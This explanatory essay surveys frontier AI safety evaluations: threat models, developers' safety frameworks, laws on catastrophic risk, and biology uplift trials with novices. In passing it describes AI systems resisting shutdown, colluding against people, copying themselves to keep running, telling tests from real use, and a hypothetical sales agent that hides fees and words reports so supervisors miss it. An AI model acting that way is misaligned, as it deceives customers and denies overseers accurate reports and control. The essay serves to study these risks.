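# Which harms frontier AI safety evaluations cover: misuse, misalignment and slow cumulative harms

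## What a safety evaluation is, and four ways an AI system can cause harm

A safety evaluation is a structured test for capabilities or tendencies in an AI model that could lead to harm. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, run these tests before they release a model and sometimes afterwards. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do the same. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, who may use it and with what safeguards.

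Which models count as "frontier" changes as models improve. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) uses the term for models that come close to or exceed the average ability of the best existing ones, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of behaviours. Both criteria matter for safety, because a more capable model is useful for more things, including harmful ones, and researchers understand a novel model less well.

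### From a threat model to a system card

Most developers worry that a chatbot might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Turning that worry into a test takes several steps, and most of the field's terms refer to one of them.

The work starts with a threat model, which describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and how bad it would be. Here that means describing the amateur, the stages between getting a pathogen and releasing it, and the stage at which amateurs usually fail. The developer then picks a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards or a halt become necessary. Choosing this threshold is difficult. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider one at which a model "meaningfully" increases the harm an amateur could do with a bioweapon. In their Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they concede that defining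 "meaningfully" takes an enormous amount of threat modelling.

A developer sets out its thresholds in a safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a test is positive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these policies use if-then commitments, under which the developer tightens security, restricts access or stops if a model reaches a given level. Developers usually publish the test results in a system card, a report released with the model.

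Testers cannot give an amateur a chatbot and see whether they build a weapon, so they use proxies, such as whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. A reassuring result is only as reliable as the link between the proxy and the real harm. Testers also cannot test continuously while a model is still improving. Shah and colleagues report that developers therefore leave a buffer and look for a warning sign some months, or some amount of computing, before the model reaches the threshold.

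### Can it, and would it?

Shevlane and colleagues proposed two kinds of tests. Capability tests check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting a software vulnerability, or copying itself to other machines and earning money to keep running. Propensity tests, which they called alignment evaluations, check whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by pursuing goals that nobody gave it, resisting being shut down, or colluding with other AI systems against people.

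Their rule of thumb for combining the two was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. This rule puts capability first, so a model that cannot help with a weapon needs no special safeguard against doing so, whatever its tendencies.

Propensity is harder to establish than capability. One success shows that a model can do something, but a claim about how it tends to behave has to hold in situations that no tester has tried. A model's statement that it doesn't object to being switched off is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become better at telling a test from ordinary use. This weakens tests of capability as well as propensity, because a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

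The most useful map of the methods comes from an industry body of frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts tests by method and by objective. The methods are benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with comparable scores), red-teaming (people play the attacker and look for weaknesses) and controlled trials with human subjects. The objectives are these:

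- A maximal capability evaluation looks for the upper limit of a harmful ability. Testers normally run it after the model has learned to follow instructions and before the developer adds guardrails.
- A safeguard evaluation measures what harm remains possible once the guardrails are in place, and developers repeat it when they retrain the model or give it a new tool.
- An uplift study measures how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than without it. One group might have the model and the other only web search.

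A later report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), describes how developers run such tests in sequence. The approach that needs the fewest resources compares a new model with an older one already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores higher, testers can check whether it removes a known bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. The most demanding approach simulates a large part of the attack from end to end, with and without the model. In practice, developers don't always follow this order and may run several tests at once.

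The Forum's taxonomy covers tests done before release and separates them from later evaluations "focused on user impacts". The distinction matters for slow harms because evaluators who must finish testing before launch cannot observe months of ordinary use.

### Four kinds of harm

Shah and colleagues sort harms into four kinds by what drives them, reasoning that harms with similar drivers call for similar remedies. They identify a "key driver" for each kind.

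| Kind of harm | What happens | Key driver | Treatment in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | In scope |
| Misalignment | The AI system does something that it knows the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary | In scope |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex | Out of scope |
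| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Incentives, culture and so on | Out of scope |

The difference between misalignment and a mistake depends on whether the system "knows" the reason its output is harmful, and "knows" is deliberately defined broadly. A system "knows" the reason if it lies somewhere in the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. Lending software that marks down minority applicants is misaligned in this sense. A chatbot that unknowingly jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake, because the fact that made the joke hurtful was outside the system.

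They set aside mistakes and structural risks for different reasons. They argue that ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human mistakes very rare and should do much the same for AI. Structural risks are what they call "a much bigger category", which includes the gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over political and economic work. They don't claim that these harms are small, but say that each problem tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which a developer is poorly placed to supply.

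Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found that analysts had settled on two headings, misuse and accidents. They objected that both headings direct attention to the last step before the harm, meaning the system that failed or the person who misused the technology. Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. Better engineers might have helped, and so might less pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

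Zwetsloot and Dafoe used structure as a way of looking at any harm, including one that first looks like an accident. In the DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues make structure one kind of harm among several and split the old "accidents" into misalignment and mistakes. This loses part of the earlier idea, that any harm can be examined structurally. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on the 2019 essay, warns that a separate category of structural risk has vague boundaries. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.

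The 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues came between the two and focused attention on extreme risks. (Allan Dafoe is an author of all three.) "Extreme" meant, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the paper proposed testing for misuse and misalignment on that scale. It left out structural risks because they depend so heavily on factors outside the model that testing the model reveals less about them. Yet its examples of extreme harm include a marked decline in the quality of public debate and the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments, and it is easy to imagine either happening without misuse or misalignment. The proposal still caught on. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, describes tests for dangerous capabilities as central to understanding catastrophic AI risk and credits Shevlane and colleagues with the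 framework.

### One sales agent, four ways to do harm

Suppose a software company gives an AI agent the job of finding customers, answering their questions and closing deals.

If the company's owner is dishonest, he can tell the agent to send thousands of personally tailored messages a day selling subscriptions to a product that does not exist. This is misuse, because the harm comes from the person giving the orders and the developer of the underlying model never wanted it.

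The agent can also cause harm when its owner is honest. Suppose the developer rewarded it during training for closing deals. Customers who hear about the cancellation fee tend to decline, so the agent has learned to leave the fee out and to word its reports so that supervisors do not notice. The agent is misaligned, because nobody asked for this behavior and both the owner and the developer would reject it if they saw it.

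In the case of a mistake, the agent recommends a storage package to a medical clinic without knowing that the clinic keeps patient records, which the package cannot legally store. The customer file did not mention the records, and the agent would have recommended something else if it had known about them.

In the structural case, suppose every vendor in the industry runs an honest, competent and obedient agent. Because rivals' agents answer within seconds and follow up every day, each vendor sets its own agent to do the same. Buyers get more offers than they can handle, so they install purchasing agents to screen them, and these reject small, little-known sellers. A vendor that holds back loses sales, and buyers still get about as many offers as before. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, a harm is structural when changing any one party's behaviour would leave the level of risk roughly the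 same.

A tester with access to one agent could in principle catch the first three problems by asking it to commit fraud, comparing its reports with its conversations, and checking its advice on awkward cases. The same tester would correctly pass the agent in the last case, because nothing is wrong with the agent and the harm comes from the market as a whole.

### Cause and timing

The four kinds of harm differ by cause, while "slow" describes timing, so a slow harm can have any of the four causes. The crooked owner might have the agent add a few cents to every invoice for years. A misaligned agent might flatter its regular buyers until, after a year, they no longer ask a colleague for a second opinion. An agent that misreads one line of a tax table makes the same trivial error in every quote. Competition among vendors can push small sellers out of the market over a decade. These harms are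 all cumulative, meaning that each use does negligible harm but the total is serious.

Structural harms can also happen quickly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the view, still debated by historians, that European railways helped cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all. The railways worked as intended, and the pressure they created peaked within weeks.

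The DeepMind definitions blur this point a little because they build timing into two of the kinds. A mistake has to come from a short sequence of outputs, and a structural risk has to have a cause that extends over a long enough period for people to counteract it. The misread tax table, repeated for two years, doesn't fit that wording well. It seems cleaner to leave timing out of the definitions, because including it could lead readers to assume that all slow harms are structural and therefore not the developers' responsibility. Slow misalignment is among the things developers say they test for, though any test that lasts one conversation could miss it.

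### Four meanings of "covered"

A developer can say truthfully that it covers a harm and mean any of four things.

A company may have named the harm in a policy. The version of Anthropic's framework that Bengio and colleagues tabulated in February 2026 listed cyber operations among the covered risks, with the note "under assessment". Outsiders can learn little more from such a listing than that the company has the harm in mind.

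It may measure the harm, which means that someone runs a test and records the result, but this alone doesn't commit anyone to act on it. Developers and academics were measuring gender and racial bias, truthfulness and toxic language well before the current frameworks existed, as Shevlane and colleagues point out.

The developer may have set a threshold. Under the version of OpenAI's framework in the same table, a model that reaches the "High" level in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs security controls and safeguards, but OpenAI can still release it once those are in place.

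A test is a release-deciding evaluation if its result can delay or stop the release under a stated rule. OpenAI's "Critical" level calls for a halt to further development until safeguards meet a stricter standard. The tabulated version of Meta's framework attaches "do not release" to its "High" level and "stop development" to its "Critical" level.

The last two meanings overlap, because a threshold that requires safeguards will delay a release if the safeguards are not ready. They still differ in practice. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that a new model would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. In most places, developers write and apply even the rules that can stop their own releases. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that the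 remaining risk is acceptable.

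## How developers and laws decide which harms to test for

A developer has to decide which harms to test for before anyone designs a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangers the company has chosen and the rules it uses to choose them. Those rules exclude some harms at this stage.

OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds apply only to its three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability is added to these categories only if the risk it creates meets all five of OpenAI's criteria. One criterion is that the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with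 lesser harms.

The table applies the criteria to three harms. The criteria are OpenAI's, in shortened form, but the verdicts are not.

| Criterion | A novice makes a bioweapon | An influence campaign swings an election | Professionals slowly lose their skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | Met | Met as far as the vote; disputed after that | Arguable, through a long chain of causes |
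| Measurable: tests of the model's capabilities closely track the potential for harm | Met, through proxies | Partly met: testers can measure changes of opinion, but not changes of government | Not met: the harm depends mostly on how people use the model |
| Severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's definition | Met | Doubtful | Possible in total, hard to prove |
| Net new: nobody could do it at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of 2021 | Met for a novice | Arguable: propaganda is old, cheap personal persuasion is not | Arguable: autopilots raised the same worry earlier |
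| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly remedy it | Met | Arguable: the result is immediate, but a later vote may reverse it | Not met while retraining is still possible |

OpenAI uses bioweapons as its worked example because they fit so well. Its tests cover five stages of an attack: forming the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, formulating it and releasing it. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use tools, for instance to order materials online.

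The "net new" criterion affects even this test. Trained experts could make known pathogens before chatbots existed, so the "High" threshold concerns novices with a basic technical background. OpenAI compares what these novices could do with a model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model only with the previous one, a series of small improvements could make novices dangerous without any single model meeting the criterion. The fixed baseline therefore guards against one kind of gradual change, improvement in the models themselves.

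Election manipulation is harder to classify. Researchers can measure how far a conversation with a model shifts someone's opinion, but it is difficult to infer from that whether the model would change an election's result. The result is also not itself a death toll or an economic loss, so anyone who counts it as severe harm has to argue that the wrong winner would start a war or wreck an economy.

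Suppose hospitals let an AI system read X-rays for ten years, and radiologists lose the skill through lack of practice. When the system starts to miss a certain kind of tumour, few doctors can still catch the error. Over a decade the missed diagnoses could kill thousands, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not require the deaths to happen together. But it is hard to show that this harm meets the measurability criterion, which calls for tests of the model's capabilities. How fast radiologists lose their skill depends on training, staffing and habit. A more accurate model might speed up the loss by giving doctors less reason to check its work, so a good test score could wrongly suggest that the risk is low.

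The last criterion then excludes most slow harms, but one can still get onto the list if someone makes the case that nobody could reverse it. Hospitals that noticed the decline in time could retrain their radiologists, so that harm is neither immediate nor beyond remedy. But someone could argue that the skill would be lost for good once the last experienced teachers had retired. OpenAI accepted a roughly similar argument for AI self-improvement, which it tracks partly because a hard-to-follow acceleration in AI progress is a "potentially irremediable" risk. One of its signs of the "Critical" level is a pace of improvement that a company could sustain for several months.

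### Persuasion leaves the list

A change in criteria can alter how a developer treats a harm, as happened with persuasion. In December 2023 OpenAI published the first edition of its *Preparedness Framework*, in which it planned to rate each tracked risk before and after safeguards. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper by the risk researcher Andrew Maynard published by Future of Being Human, describes the four risks OpenAI first tracked: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. Persuasion meant using models to convince people to change their beliefs. Each risk, including persuasion, had its own scale from low to critical.

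In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for *Fortune* that OpenAI had promised at the time not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. On paper, a persuasion test could therefore have stopped a release.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It explained that many of the problems with AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, which rest on a specific definition of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, presented it as a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most".

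OpenAI pointed to other ways it addresses persuasion. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, forbids using its products to manipulate political views. The company also restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its tools and investigates influence operations by its users. It helps steer C2PA, a coalition that works on ways to show where digital content came from, and it supported bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

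OpenAI did not go through the criteria one by one, so its exact objection to persuasion must be partly inferred from how it treated other risks. In the same revision, it moved nuclear and radiological threats off the tracked list because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and nobody can study the risk fully in the open. It also moved autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, because it thought the threat models were not mature enough. Both became "Research Categories", for which OpenAI develops threat models and tests without applying its full system of thresholds. OpenAI therefore stopped tracking risks that were hard to measure or had immature threat models, but kept them in the framework. It removed persuasion from the framework altogether, which suggests that the decision was based on severity or on the view that society should deal with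 the risk.

The people Goldman and Kahn interviewed disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, whose organisation TrueMedia offered tools against AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion could be far more dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states than to an average adult. Changing the numbers would not resolve her objection, because a definition that counts casualties worldwide gives no extra weight to the people a harm affects most.

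A safety researcher at another organisation, who asked to remain anonymous, thought the change reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories, so a high persuasion score is not necessarily bad. However, OpenAI kept its cybersecurity category, even though the ability to find flaws also helps both attackers and defenders.

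OpenAI dropped its public commitment on persuasion. Maynard accepts that the company's remaining measures are real, but he calls them discretionary because they have no published thresholds, no responses fixed in advance and no archive of versions in which outsiders could follow the company's thinking. The Model Spec, for example, is a goal for training, and OpenAI can still sell a model that falls short of it. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, which covers helping users to make their own decisions. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

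### What the laws count

Lawmakers were writing their own lists of harms while OpenAI was narrowing its list. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces the clause on thresholds. Developers choose the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk", a term the law defines, and must describe how they define and assess those thresholds.

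OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how it meets such laws, gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". This is much lower than the threshold in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, where the number of deaths is in the thousands and the sum of money is hundreds of times larger.

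The lower figures make no difference for slow harms, because the words "single incident" rule out adding up harm from separate incidents. Suppose an AI system contributed to one death a week, each in a different city and for a slightly different reason. After a year the total would be 52, but no single incident would have caused more than one death. The radiologists' case is excluded for the same reason. Under the Preparedness Framework, one could at least add up the missed diagnoses over ten years and compare the total with the definition of severe harm.

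New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers later amended it to follow California's law more closely.

The European Union starts from a broader idea. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind the Code are binding. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess:

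- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyber offence
- loss of control over a model
- harmful manipulation

Signatories have to look for further systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This duty is not limited to harms from a single incident, so it can include harms that build up over years. For example, a developer could already identify the loss of professional skills as a systemic risk.

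In the passage that METR quotes, the Code says signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities, though developers may add other measures. A slow harm can therefore meet the Code's broad definition of risk and still be hard to write tiers for, because no model capability closely tracks it. The same problem excluded it from OpenAI's list. A developer that doubts it could write such tiers also has a reason not to identify the risk in the first place.

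Harmful manipulation is one of the four harms on the Code's list, though its inclusion once looked uncertain. In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft had changed testing for disinformation and threats to democracy from a requirement to something companies could consider, Goldman and Kahn reported.

### Back as "harmful manipulation"

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It covers the same four risks as the European Code, including persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped thirteen months earlier and now lists under a new name. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. That framework still doesn't include persuasion.

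OpenAI's 2026 document also brings manipulation back only in part. It sets out three capability tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, although it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as provisional. It gives no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but says it is still at an early stage in working out how to assess manipulation. It also believes that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than evaluations before release. The document doesn't state any manipulation result that would keep a model off the market, whereas a bad persuasion result could have done so in 2023.

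This is hard to reconcile with the European requirement for measurable tiers. But the published document only summarizes the longer framework that OpenAI maintains under the Code, and the full text may contain more.

The new definition also leaves out much of what makes manipulation a slow harm. OpenAI describes the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, all of which are deliberate. But opinion might also shift a good deal over several years without any strategy or campaign, if hundreds of millions of people asked the same chatbot about politics and some accident of training made its answers lean slightly one way. Monitoring after release could in principle detect this, since it can follow months of use, but a team that looks for coordinated accounts would miss it.

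OpenAI told reporters on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI thought that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promised to "evolve" the framework but gave no date.

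In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models became Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first Critical model but still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the framework in force. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases and a safety review at each stage of development. Searches that month found no rewritten Preparedness Framework.

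A rewrite would not necessarily widen the list of harms. The changes OpenAI announced in August concern monitoring its models, aligning them and keeping them inside secure environments. These changes all address misuse or misalignment, and none concerns manipulation or slow harm.

### Other companies' lists

OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria. Other companies' lists look similar. METR compared the frameworks of twelve developers as they stood in December 2025 and found that the most common threat models were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. Every company except Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, listed biological or similar weapons in some form.

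Anthropic's list, in version 2.2 of its framework, was close to OpenAI's. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous AI research, and cyber operations, but not persuasion. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework was broader, covering misalignment and harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and machine-learning research.

Google DeepMind also builds its framework around severe harm. It works out the main paths by which a model could cause such harm, then sets its thresholds at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow each path. Its framework includes manipulation, so a focus on severe harm doesn't by itself rule manipulation out. OpenAI excludes it because of how it defines and weighs severity.

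Google DeepMind's method is also limited by its assumption that a harm requires some ability models still lack. This assumption is reasonable for a novel pathogen, but less so for the loss of skills, which might require only a model that reads X-rays fairly well and a hospital that wants to save money.

Only two companies listed harms that are usually spread over many small decisions. Cohere included illegal discrimination in its models' output, and the chipmaker NVIDIA included unlawful discrimination "at-scale" along with persuasion and manipulation. According to METR, both companies emphasise risks in particular fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophes. They had the most inclusive lists, but neither had capability thresholds, so they had promised less about how they would respond to a test result. No company in METR's comparison listed a loss of skills, growing dependence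 on AI or the weakening of institutions as a threat model.

A developer could make up for a short list of harms by searching for dangers it has not thought of. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies promise to do so. The study, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

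Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. They work from categories fixed in advance and describe no process for noticing dangers outside them. This is a serious weakness especially for slow harms, because a harm that starts small and has no obvious culprit is unlikely to be in the initial categories. It also makes the European duty to look for further risks more important, since few companies had committed to anything like it.

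Stelling and colleagues graded what companies put in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also point out that low scores may be natural for a young field compared with industries that have had decades of practice. Still, some of the gap looks avoidable, because a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

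Stelling and colleagues found much of the language too vague to hold anyone to. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which specifies thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars, is fairly precise by comparison, so outsiders can at least see what it excludes. Vagueness also matters legally. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what would count as a violation.

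### Why these harms and not others

Maynard calls the harms that such lists leave out "orphan risks". He compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and found that sudden, quantifiable dangers appeared in all kinds of documents. Harms that are harder to quantify, such as manipulation, appeared where the law required disclosure but were missing from most of the frameworks that companies wrote for themselves. He calls the gap between a company's chosen list and its regulators' list the "safety differential".

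He proposes that a risk has to pass four filters to survive in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. In plain terms, it helps if someone can test for the harm, if the harm is very large, if an outsider could check what the company did about it, and if acting on it would not set the company back against its rivals. (The paper is a preprint with an odd history. It builds on a draft by Fable 5, a model made by one of the companies it studies, which Maynard then spent three days rewriting.)

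OpenAI's own explanation is that only a limited number of capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and it wants to concentrate its strictest procedures on those. It handles other harms with usage rules, monitoring and investigations, which it considers better suited to them. On this view, OpenAI still addresses persuasion, but through these other measures. Whether that justifies leaving persuasion off the list depends on what wider testing would cost and who should do it.

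The two accounts agree on measurability and severity, since both words appear among OpenAI's published criteria. They disagree about whether companies avoid tracking harms when doing so would put them at a competitive disadvantage, which no company would be likely to print as a criterion. The evidence on this is mixed. Cybersecurity and AI self-improvement would be strange choices if companies simply avoided such harms, because customers pay for coding ability and developers want help with their own research. Tracking cybersecurity has been a considerable burden for OpenAI. In 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it estimated that its new monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

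Some developers' rules do take competition into account, though. OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It must confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. This is stronger evidence that competition affects how companies handle the risks on their lists than that it determines which risks they list.

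Maynard's best evidence is the timing of persuasion's return. He sees little sign that manipulation suddenly became more likely between April 2025 and May 2026, whereas California and the EU started to influence what companies had to publish. OpenAI's account doesn't explain the timing, but it explains the form of the return fairly well. The company said in 2025 that persuasion called for remedies outside its framework, and in 2026 it still preferred monitoring to tests before release. So far, the law has changed what OpenAI has to name much more than what it tests.

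## Misuse: testing whether a model helps people do serious harm

In misuse, a user who wants to cause harm asks a model for help and gets further than they would have alone. Testers cannot watch this happen, so they start with a threat model and design a harmless proxy task based on it. They use people's results on that task to estimate the uplift, which is how much the model helps, and then compare the uplift with a capability threshold to decide which safeguards are needed.

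A mistake at any step can invalidate the conclusion. For instance, if attackers usually fail for lack of money, a test of their laboratory knowledge will reveal little about the danger.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and that people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise and resources. The fear is that a widely available AI model could supply the expertise. No large AI-assisted attack has happened, so nobody can check this reasoning against a real case.

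### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the difference in success rate between people who have the model and similar people who don't. If 10 percent succeed without it and 15 percent succeed with it, the uplift is five percentage points.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) favors dividing the two rates, which gives 1.5 in this example. A ratio is easier to compare across tasks with different scoring, but it can mislead when success is rare. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent is a fivefold uplift but adds only four successes per thousand attempts. How alarming that is depends on how many people would try and how much damage each could do. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, which the paper treats as a warning sign that the model has made something newly possible.

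They recommend testing three groups: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone helps show whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its answer. People working without the model should still have search engines and other ordinary tools, since an attacker would have them.

The word "uplift" causes some confusion because researchers also use it for harmless gains, such as faster programming. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing "human uplift study" with a description that names the study design, the AI system, the outcome, the people and the comparison.

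### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this kind in a physical laboratory, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices and on the network.

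Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to use harmless materials to complete tasks that together resembled producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the supplies themselves. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than how well the safeguards worked.

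The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The uplift was therefore minus 1.4 percentage points, and the ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79.

The models may still have helped. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6 percent of novices succeeded with the internet alone, the success rate with models could be anywhere from under 2 percent to about 17 percent. The result is compatible with models that greatly reduced novices' chances and with models that more than doubled them. It does count against a very large effect. The interval ends well below the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect a safety study might be designed to detect.

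The interval is wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the success rate they saw without models, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers also looked for smaller signs of help. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the data, the researchers chose a further analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that models raised success on a typical single task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Most plausibly, the models helped modestly but rarely enough for anyone to complete the whole sequence.

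The participants with models seem to have noticed the models' limits. Over the eight weeks, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Were the hands or the answers to blame?

One explanation for the low success rate is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. If that is the main obstacle, better chatbots might not change much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer the less comforting explanation that the models had often given wrong advice. They found this by reviewing the participants' chats and notebooks with colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND.

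They examined a planning step that participants could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that the rest lacked practical skill. But according to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and a workable method, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41 percent, instead of 21. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift.

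Models also helped novices with computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also did better than experts without models on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

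Both studies used models of roughly the same generation, so the gap between 0.79 and 4.16 probably comes mainly from the tasks. One study counts a correct answer on a screen as a success, while the other requires someone to keep cells alive for weeks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two results, draws the same distinction between digital analysis and physical work. That distinction may not last, since the review also describes a system in which AI models plan routine cell culture and a two-armed robot carries it out about as well as a person.

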